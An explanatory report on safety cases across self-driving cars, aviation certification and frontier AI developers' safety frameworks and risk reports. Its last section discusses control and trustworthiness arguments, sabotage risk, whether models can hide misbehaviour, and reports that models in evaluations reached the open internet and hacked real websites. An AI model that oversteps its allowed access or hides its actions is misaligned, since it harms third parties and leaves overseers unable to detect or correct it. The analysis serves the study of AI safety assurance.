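In October 2020, six months after UL published UL 4600, Waymo opened a taxi service in Phoenix to the public with nobody behind the wheel. The company had begun in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) explained how Waymo had decided its cars were ready. By then the cars had driven themselves more than 20 million miles, but only 74,000 without a human driver ready to take over. That was far fewer than the roughly 4 million needed to test for injuries, so Waymo had to rely mostly on simulation, track tests and drives with an employee at the wheel.

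Waymo had few standards to turn to. Beuse, who had moved from Uber to the driverless-truck company Aurora, told Congress that US guidance in 2017 had listed only three for developers to consider. Webb and colleagues reviewed the newer ones, including UL 4600, and found no widely accepted answer to how safe is safe enough. Waymo would use its own combination of methods.

### What Waymo and Aurora took from the standards

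Aurora has run trucks commercially without drivers in Texas since April 2025. Both companies base their claims on a safety case, but they have used the existing standards differently:

| Document | Waymo | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, on malfunctions | Uses its definitions but does not rely on it strictly | Planned early on to comply |
| SOTIF documents | Called its analyses consistent with the interim version but not dependent on it; later used the full standard's terms | Planned early on to use the draft interim version for reference only |
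| UL 4600 | Uses its definition of a safety case and describes it as a minimum list of topics | Names it as a benchmark for an outside review |
| Best practices from an industry consortium, AVSC | An auditor checked its safety case programme against them | An auditor checked its safety management against them |

Webb and colleagues thought ISO 26262 was an imperfect fit for driverless cars because its analysis covers each item separately, while many of the cars' hazards come from interactions between systems and from the variety of traffic.

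*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), Waymo's later account, starts from the claim that the service poses no unreasonable risk. It sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design (such as a blind spot between sensors), its driving, or the running of the service (such as a malicious person getting into a car). Waymo writes a criterion for each of its test methods, and in the safety case it has to argue that the criterion is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the cars meet it.

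Waymo uses one method to simulate conflicts that other road users start, such as a driver running a red light. In each group of scenarios, its software has to do at least as well as a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. This method does not test whether the car starts conflicts itself, so another has to cover that. Waymo records such limits in the safety case, along with the alternatives it rejected and its reasons. Favarò and colleagues say they added these entries to counter the confirmation bias that Leveson had warned about.

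Outsiders can study this reasoning but not the safety case itself. Favarò and colleagues describe their earlier paper as "a methods paper, not a results paper". *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to approve a release but leaves out the targets. For example, it states that Waymo limits how often its cars may get stranded in traffic, but doesn't give the limit. The paper says industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. That is a fair reason not to propose the targets as a standard, but Waymo must already have had its own targets to approve its releases.

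Aurora writes separate safety cases for test trucks with an operator on board and for driverless trucks, according to its *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring*. An early Aurora plan for test vehicles relied on the operator always being able to take control, and a driverless truck needs other evidence in place of that claim. In its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022), Aurora promised not to launch its trucks until the safety case for driverless operation was complete, though the company itself decided when it was complete.

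Both companies have brought in outsiders. Waymo (2025) reported that the testing company TÜV SÜD had reviewed its policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that its safety case programme followed the AVSC's guidance and ISO 15026-2, a standard on assurance cases. The audit examined how Waymo manages its safety argument, so it would not necessarily catch an argument that was well managed but wrong, one of the failings Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases.

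Edge Case, the company that helped write UL 4600, reviewed Aurora's safety case, and Aurora announced the review in June 2026. Edge Case examined the structure of the whole case and chose a sample of claims to check against the evidence. But Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora disclosed this in the announcement and said he has no part in choosing projects or influencing reports. The review is still useful evidence, though less independent than one by a firm without such a tie.

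### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo could compare their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas. The approximate counts below follow from the percentages and differences it publishes:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
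| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. For the human baseline, Waymo uses police records and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The baseline counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles whose mileage is included. Using the number of human crashes instead would make Waymo look almost twice as bad by comparison.

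Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which works in its favour. Without this adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes falls to about 696 and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The choice of baseline also explains much of the variation between cities. Waymo's injury rate is between 0.5 and 0.9 crashes per million miles in every city, but the human rate it uses is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco would still be large against the Phoenix baseline, at 66%.

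An independent study supports the main finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes for most of that time, so the researchers kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

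According to Waymo's summary of a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people, so newer cars do not explain the difference either. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles* still gives a much worse figure, 9.1 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.1 for conventional ones. Those numbers match a 2015 University of Michigan study that had data on only 11 crashes of early test cars.

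The evidence about deaths is much weaker. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives American drivers a fatal crash rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, three or four fatal crashes would be expected over the distance Waymo has driven. This is only a rough guide because the national rate includes motorways and country roads. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. Waymo did not cause that crash, but it counts in any comparison that ignores fault.

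Waymo says it has too few miles to analyse deaths separately, so it includes them with serious injuries. The three crashes in that category could all have been fatal, which would be about the number expected from human drivers, or only one might have been. The sharp fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, since speeding and drunkenness contribute to both, but does not prove that there were fewer.

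Waymo also simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But because the simulations reconstruct human crashes, they cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

Crash counts can also miss dangerous behaviour. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. No child had been hurt, so the violations did not affect the injury figures. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that regulators should consider legal and ethical questions as well as whether a fleet reduces harm overall.

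Waymo doesn't treat its crash record as proof that its cars are safe enough. The record combines data from many versions of the software, and Waymo has to approve each new version before anyone knows how it performs in service.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco in 2023. In April that year it announced that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers in similar conditions.

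On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran into her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, a maneuver that keeps the car from blocking traffic after a minor collision. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

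The next day Cruise's staff met regulators and city officials. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the staff had tried to show a video of the whole event and relied on it to convey what had happened. Connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise also left it out of its first written report to NHTSA.

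California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information and that its cars were not safe for the public. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service that December.

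Cruise's collision figures could have been accurate without revealing the fault that led it to recall its software. At the time of the recall, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a million miles of driving had only about a 10% chance of including one. To find the fault in advance, someone would have had to ask what the car does after a collision if it misjudges where the person is.

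The regulators depended on Cruise for the video, the sensor data and the explanation. They could penalise the company once they learned of the omission, but had no routine way to discover it. Outsiders still cannot calculate Cruise's crash rate from federal data. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars, but companies do not have to report how far their cars drive, and Waymo was the only company in the study that did so voluntarily.

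### Two provisional ISO documents

ISO was meanwhile trying to fill the machine-learning gaps that Salay and Radlak had found in the standards. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains why a committee could not just add machine learning to the existing tables of methods. For software, older standards prescribe techniques for each integrity level without saying how effective they have to be, so nobody can tell which new technique would be equivalent. The failure targets are also too strict for trained models, which commonly misclassify between one input in ten and one in a thousand. At the highest level of IEC 61508, a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The paper proposes asking developers to argue that their chosen measures are sufficient for the particular system.

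ISO took a similar approach in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It adapts ISO 26262 and extends the SOTIF standard for components that use AI, mainly machine learning. It adds guidance on choosing and checking training data, analysing a model's errors, monitoring the model in use, and combining the results into a safety argument. For a pedestrian detector, the developer might have to show that the data include enough people in wheelchairs or dark clothing, and that the rest of the car can cope when the detector misses someone. Because it is a publicly available specification, ISO has until the end of 2030 to convert it to another type of ISO document or withdraw it.

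ISO/TS 5083 followed in 2025, replacing ISO/TR 4804, a technical report from 2020. It covers the whole automated driving system at levels 3 and 4, including design, testing, cybersecurity and the safety case. It helps a company argue that the complete vehicle is good enough, as ISO/PAS 8800 does for a trained component. Waymo had already used a draft of ISO/TS 5083. Favarò and colleagues quote the draft's call for explicit limits on the risk from every known source of harm, tied to the conditions in which the car will drive. The developer still has to choose and defend those limits.

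### Safety cases enter the law

A United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. The UN Regulation is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, including EU members, Britain and Japan. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

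| Jurisdiction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation | Adopted, but not yet in force because countries have six months to object |
| UN Global Technical Regulation | Adopted; countries that voted for it must start their own rule-making but need not complete it |
| European Union | Binding rules since 2022 |
| Britain | Act passed in 2024; government plans full implementation for the second half of 2027 |
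| United States | Compulsory crash reports; safety cases voluntary under federal law |
| China | UL 4600 adopted as a standard |

The UN texts require much of what Waymo and Aurora did voluntarily. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life and must show that their simulators are credible. They must also test on tracks and real roads, write a safety case, and monitor and report on vehicles after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The UN Regulation, unlike UL 4600, requires the company to satisfy a public authority.

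The drafters did not add a numerical pass mark. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the working group, explained in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This avoids fixing thresholds before anyone knows the right ones, even though the text took about ten years to finish, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It also leaves room for disagreements like those FAA offices had over DO-178B. The working group has drafted guidance with explanations and examples, which creates no new obligations.

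Older vehicle regulations also need changing where they assume a human driver. In November 2025 the experts reviewing them warned that the amendments might not all be ready by June and suggested submitting some that November, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025).

The EU's earlier Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to show an absence of unreasonable risk and takes human driving as the baseline, as *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) explains. The regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this criterion, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's total. A manufacturer that adopts this criterion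 will still need a safety case to argue that its cars meet it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Waymo's crash comparison would not be enough to show this, because its baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says nobody has good mileage figures for unimpaired drivers alone. Waymo's simulated driver, who always watches the danger, is closer to the British test, but only for conflicts that other road users start. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A British regulator in the same position as California's could therefore rely on a specific offence.

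American federal law has changed least. In 2021 Waymo suggested that regulators begin by having manufacturers certify their own safety cases. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which companies would give the agency more data and have independent assessors examine their safety cases and safety management. A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require safety cases. UL Standards & Engagement notes that some states have their own requirements, such as California's permits.

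China's adoption of UL 4600 spreads the method further, but there too, manufacturers have to follow a safety standard only if the government makes it mandatory.

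## Multi-core processors and machine learning in aircraft, 2014–2026

When RTCA and EUROCAE finished DO-178C in 2011, civil aircraft did not yet use multi-core processors, chips with two or more cores that run programs at the same time. The guideline assumes a single core that executes instructions in order. Equipment makers wanted multi-core chips because they were faster and each could replace several older ones. *Multi-core Processors* (2016), a position paper by the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of aviation regulators, adds that many single-core chips were likely to become obsolete. Regulators therefore could not have kept aircraft on single-core chips for long by refusing multi-core ones.

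### How one program can delay another

The cores on a chip usually share memory and the internal connections to it. When two programs try to use the same memory at once, the chip makes one of them wait, which regulators call interference.

Suppose a flight-control program has to finish its work every 10 milliseconds. Running alone, it takes 6 milliseconds: 2 calculating and 4 waiting for memory. Then a map display on another core starts reading large amounts of data. If this makes the waits two and a half times as long, the flight-control program needs 12 milliseconds and misses its deadline. Neither program has a bug, and they never exchange data, so an engineer who tested each one by itself would pass both.

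Engineers can limit the memory traffic the display creates. If the limit keeps waits to one and a half times their normal length, the flight-control program finishes in 8 milliseconds. Engineers then have to show that the limit holds in the worst case, preferably on the real chip. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) points out that a simulation is less likely to reproduce the delays because chipmakers keep the internal mechanisms secret.

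### From a position paper to formal guidance

CAST's first paper on the subject, CAST-32, allowed at most two active cores, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Multi-Core Ready to Become Airborne*. The 2016 revision, CAST-32A, lifted that limit. CAST printed a warning on every page that the paper was not official policy or guidance.

Regulators meanwhile applied much the same requirements one project at a time. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) agreed on a common text in 2015. EASA attached it to projects as a "certification review item", and the FAA used "issue papers", both similar in purpose to the special conditions for the A320. A manufacturer could therefore claim to have met its regulator's terms for a project, but could not yet cite a published means of compliance.

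| Date | Document | Standing | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | CAST-32 | Position paper | Two active cores allowed |
| 2015 | Text agreed by EASA and the FAA | Terms for individual projects | Both authorities ask for the same things |
| November 2016 | CAST-32A | Position paper | No limit on active cores |
| October 2020 | Joint draft | Open for comment | Same objectives, with minor revisions |
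| January 2022 | AMC 20-193 | Means of compliance in Europe | Programs may switch cores in flight, within strict limits |
| January 2024 | AC 20-193 | Means of compliance in the United States | Nearly the same content as the European text |

Aviation Today's *EASA and FAA to Issue Further Guidance on Multicore Certification This Year* (February 2020) reported that formal guidance would appear within the year. EASA took two years to issue it, and the FAA took four. The delay did not stop anyone from certifying a multi-core system, because project-specific terms were available throughout, but each project needed its own paperwork. EASA's *Regular update of AMC-20* (2020) lists removing that paperwork among its aims.

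EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) has nine objectives for software at levels A and B. Six of them apply in full at level C, where a seventh is sometimes optional, and none apply at levels D and E. At levels A and B, the manufacturer has to identify every channel through which programs could interfere with each other and check that its remedy works. It must also show that the programs together never demand more than the chip can supply, and contain any failure of the chip, if necessary with an independent "safety net". A manufacturer may test programs separately if it can prove that none ever takes more than its share of time or memory. Otherwise, it generally has to test them all running together.

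Both authorities left out some features, including simultaneous multithreading, in which a single core runs several strands of software at once. The FAA says its own and the industry's experience with this is "currently insufficient" for guidance. A manufacturer can still propose to use it, but will have to supply the safety argument itself.

EASA turned the project terms into guidance because of "positive experience" with them, according to its *Regular update of AMC-20* (2022). It received 229 comments on a package that also covered lightning and radio interference, and none disagreed with the proposal. But EASA did not publish the number of projects, the faults found or how the systems performed in service. In 2020 it expected the new guidance to have no effect on safety, but in 2022 it expected an improvement. The experience shows that manufacturers and regulators could work with the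 objectives, which Elliott could not report of DO-178A, but it does not show how many failures the objectives prevent.

The final guidance also omitted some of CAST's reasoning. CAST had explained at length why it exempted "lock-step" chips, whose cores run the same program and compare results, so that interference would show up as a disagreement. The UK CAA suggested in *EASA CRT application* (2020) that such explanations would help less experienced applicants. EASA's final text describes lock-step in a sentence, while the FAA's only lists the exemption. In *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (2026), Sharp, Standish and colleagues were still working on an aid for people who have to apply the guidance.

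### Why nobody can trace a trained network

Multi-core chips added work to DO-178C but left its basic method intact. An inspector could still trace each requirement to the code that implements it, which is not possible with machine learning.

A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image might be required to locate the runway's edges to within two metres. In ordinary software, an inspector could ask to see the lines of code that meet this requirement. The network consists of a short program that multiplies and adds, and perhaps millions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. The inspector can trace the program to a requirement to multiply and add correctly, but can't trace any single weight to a requirement, because what the network has learned about runways is spread across the weights.

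Coverage testing fails less obviously. One photograph may run nearly every line of the short program, so the developer could report almost full coverage after very little testing. The tests would also miss unintended functions, such as a network that has learned to look for approach lights instead of the runway, because no unexecuted code would reveal them.

EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of its AI working group, describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic. That is misleading for a network whose weights no longer change, because it normally gives the same answer to the same image. But nobody can work out from the requirements what it will do with a new image. A multi-core chip is closer to being non-deterministic, since a program's timing can depend on what programs on the other cores are doing.

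Other methods of checking also have gaps. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing lacks adequate measures of coverage, and that mathematical verification is difficult for large networks and for properties that no formula defines, such as being a runway.

### Draft rules and a draft standard

EASA began with concept papers, which give companies an early view of what it is likely to ask for. It sorts AI systems by how much they do without a person:

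| Level | What the AI does | Concept paper that first covered it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no link to decisions | – |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Issue 1, 2021 |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Issue 2, March 2024 |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Proposed Issue 3, June 2026 |

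The papers replace the missing trace with what EASA calls learning assurance, which requires the developer to justify the training data as well as the code. For the runway detector, that means specifying which runways, weather and lighting the data must include, checking that they do, and testing the trained network on images it has not seen. The developer must then check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the tested one. The data therefore serves partly as a detailed specification, though a gap in the data is harder to notice than a missing requirement.

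EASA also asks for explainability, which means giving people usable information about how the system reached a result. An engineer investigating an error needs far more of this information than a pilot with ten seconds to decide. An explanation can help either of them find a mistake, but a result can be wrong even when its explanation is plausible.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. The rules cover AI that assists people or works with them. A planned second proposal would apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

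The FAA has made less progress towards rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, which Alur and colleagues list among current efforts on safety standards, is a plan, not a means of compliance. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses.

Both authorities could eventually accept a standard that SAE and EUROCAE are writing together, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Their joint committee, formed in 2019, first studied why existing standards could not be relied on for AI, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. It released a draft of the new standard for comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from that month, gave a target publication date of June 2026,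 which has since been pushed back by six months.

| Document | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published; guidance for levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Proposed text; ten-week consultation opened in June |
| EASA's first rule proposal | Comments closed in March; responses still awaited on 10 September |
| EASA's second rule proposal | Still to come on 10 September |
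| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024; sets no requirements |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in late October; publication planned for 31 December |

A company with a trained network therefore has plenty of material to read but no finished aviation standard with which to claim compliance. It is in a similar position to a multi-core manufacturer in 2015, except that regulators had by then agreed what to ask for. EUROCAE does not plan to publish worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until June 2027.

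### Restricting use until the evidence grows

Regulators can also allow a technology early but limit its use. For example, they allowed multi-core chips with two cores before allowing chips with more.

FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system developed by Kairós Aeroespacial, shows what such a limit might look like for AI. It is designed to help crews organize information, compare options and notice uncertainty. The company says the pilot still makes the decisions and can trace the system's reasoning. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the system was one of ten finalists, from 50 entries, in a contest at an EASA conference in September 2026. Conference visitors voted for the winners, so the selection is not an approval and is little evidence of safety.

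Leaving the decision to the pilot is a safeguard only if the pilot has the time and information to spot the system's error. Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly correct MCAS. EASA's levels are based on who decides, not on how much harm a mistake could do, so a level 1 system that recommends the wrong airport during an engine fire could still contribute to a crash. It would be safer to limit the system to tasks where an unnoticed mistake has only minor effects.

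By the zero-failure formula, a fleet of 100 aircraft could support the tolerable rate for major failures within about a year, but airlines would retire the fleet long before it could do so for hazardous or catastrophic ones. Good service experience could therefore justify loosening the limits on a network from tasks whose failure would be minor to tasks whose failure would be major, but no further. Restrictions can replace a standard for a few years only for these less severe failures. For more severe ones, the developer needs an argument about how it built the system, which ARP6983/ED-324 is supposed to support.

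The calculation also explains the usual ban on learning in service. If the weights change every night, the hours flown before the change no longer count in full. Hours also count only if someone would notice a failure. If a pilot ignores a bad suggestion and tells nobody, the failure is missing from the record.

An independent monitor can allow more ambitious uses. Suppose the runway detector makes a dangerous error on one landing in 1,000, and a monitor using satellite navigation misses one such error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error goes undetected on one landing in a million. But suppose half the errors happen in certain mountain valleys, where the monitor misses one in ten because it receives satellite signals poorly. A dangerous error then goes undetected on about one landing in 20,000, which is 50 times as often.

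Banning the system from those valleys would remove most of the danger, but it would also stop the fleet from gathering the evidence needed to lift the ban. The developer could still gather that evidence by running the network in the background there while the crew lands the aircraft, and checking its outputs afterwards.

Monitors have a more basic limit, which Alur and colleagues describe as the lack of ground truth while a system is running. An aircraft can check a runway detector against satellite navigation, but if a network classifies a distant speck as a bird, the aircraft may have no other way to check whether it is a drone.

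Restrictions also do harm when they keep useful systems out of aircraft. EASA did not assess the impact of its multi-core guidance, so its documents don't show what benefits were lost under the earlier limits. A limit to advisory uses would have allowed the software that warns pilots about terrain, which has saved many lives. Restrictions do the most harm when they exclude systems that can help only by acting on their own.

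A neural network that could land a small aircraft 95% of the time would be far too unreliable as an everyday autopilot, but it would greatly improve the chances of passengers who cannot fly and whose only pilot has collapsed. A rule based only on the harm a failed landing could do would keep the network from those passengers.

The regulator would still have to consider flights where nothing is wrong. If the system took over by mistake once in 10 million hours and the pilot could not stop it, it would cause 5 × 10⁻⁹ crashes per hour, five times the limit for a catastrophic failure. If pilots could override it nine times out of ten, the rate would fall to half the limit. The developer could build the switch and the override from ordinary software under DO-178C, and would not have to claim that the network is nearly perfect.

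## Safety arguments by frontier AI developers, 2023–2026

When companies first had to explain why their frontier AI models were safe enough to release, they had no standard to follow, so they wrote their own policies. The developer of a network that only finds runways can describe what a dangerous mistake would look like. But people use a frontier model to write software, plan experiments or ask about chemistry, and its developer can't list everything they will want from it. No accident record covers the harms that worry developers most, such as an engineered pandemic.

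### Policies that companies wrote for themselves

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the early versions, companies promised that if tests showed a model had reached a certain capability, they would have certain safeguards in place or hold the model back.

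| Date | Framework | Main rule or change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Capability levels with matching safeguards |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Release only if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, updated version | A company body must accept a safety case before general release of a model that reaches a critical capability |
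| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Two levels, High and Critical, each tied to specific commitments |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Regular risk reports; company plans separated from advice to the industry |

OpenAI gave itself more discretion in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI explains that a model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could open new routes. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI was still using the two levels in August 2026.

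Anthropic revised its rewritten framework four times between February and July 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for AI systems that could:

- help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
- replace the rare experts needed to design new ones
- sabotage an organisation that relies on them heavily
- automate research in sensitive fields, above all AI research itself

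Anthropic thinks that at each threshold a developer should make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. It suggests likely ingredients, such as monitoring and protection against theft, but says it can't yet specify the tests and safeguards in detail. This approach is goal-based, like that of UL 4600, and avoids codifying requirements too early. But nobody has defined a strong argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is, and says third parties should eventually judge the arguments. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer judge the company's arguments.

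Anthropic also declines to promise to follow all this advice on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It does promise to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Aircraft makers mostly avoid this problem because an authority holds them all to the same rules.

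Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies, complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. GovAI is right that a promise a company will drop under pressure gives false reassurance. But outsiders now have to judge an argument, which is much harder than checking whether Anthropic had kept a conditional promise.

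### The safety-case proposals of 2024

While companies were publishing frameworks, researchers borrowed the safety case from older industries. Unlike a framework, which covers all of a company's models, a safety case covers one system in a given setting. Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument, which *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares with traditional safety engineering.

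| Argument | Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting | The tests missed an ability |
| Control | Existing measures would prevent the outcome | Someone gets round a safeguard or switches it off |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the outcome but reliably behaves as intended | Its good behaviour doesn't extend beyond the tests |
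| Deference | A trusted AI adviser judges the model safe | The adviser shares the model's faults |

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched an inability argument for a chatbot open to anyone with an account. The objective was to keep the annual chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in 10 million. Experts would set capability limits, and the developer would use test results to show that the model stayed within them. The case would include a margin for improvements users might get from a year of better prompts and tools. If the model's abilities outgrew that margin, the developer would have to write a new case.

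Buhl and colleagues offered the sketch as an illustration and did not claim that it was sound. Supporting the sketch's objective from experience would take about 30 million years of use without such an event, according to the zero-failure formula. The developer would therefore depend almost entirely on the argument that a model within the limits can't cause the harm. Buhl and colleagues add that, besides following a framework, the developer must explain why models below its thresholds are safe.

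### Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's warning

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic followed this pilot with a fuller risk report in February 2026. In one section, the company claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research.

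METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed that section and had access to some unpublished material. METR (2026) did not think the evidence supported the claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. Its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

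METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the company's argument for it poor, and the second finding is more important. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own later tests supported it, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which was updated in anticipation of changes to the report, still found Anthropic's support inadequate.

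Anthropic's next risk report appeared on 14 August 2026 and runs to 186 pages. It covers dangers from misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls a model's processing misaligned if a fully informed, reasonable person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic set for the model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. Anthropic divides misalignment into the forms it knows about, unknown forms that affect many situations, and unknown forms that affect only some. For each, it reasons from:

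risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic argues that the known forms do little harm, and that it would probably have noticed a form that affected many situations. It is less confident about the rest but expects safeguards to stop most of the harm. These claims would justify a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because of its uncertainty. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the rating in February was "very low".

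Mowshowitz points out that the formula, though it resembles those engineers use for hardware, is only an accounting identity. It is true whatever the numbers are, and nobody knows how to measure them. Much of the argument also depends on the claim that current models are bad at hiding what they do. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Safety engineers call this a single point of failure and would normally add a second, independent safeguard.

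Mowshowitz also doubted that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model. During evaluations, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only when it reviewed old records after a similar failure at OpenAI. Mowshowitz still thought the report revealed a good deal that the company could have withheld.

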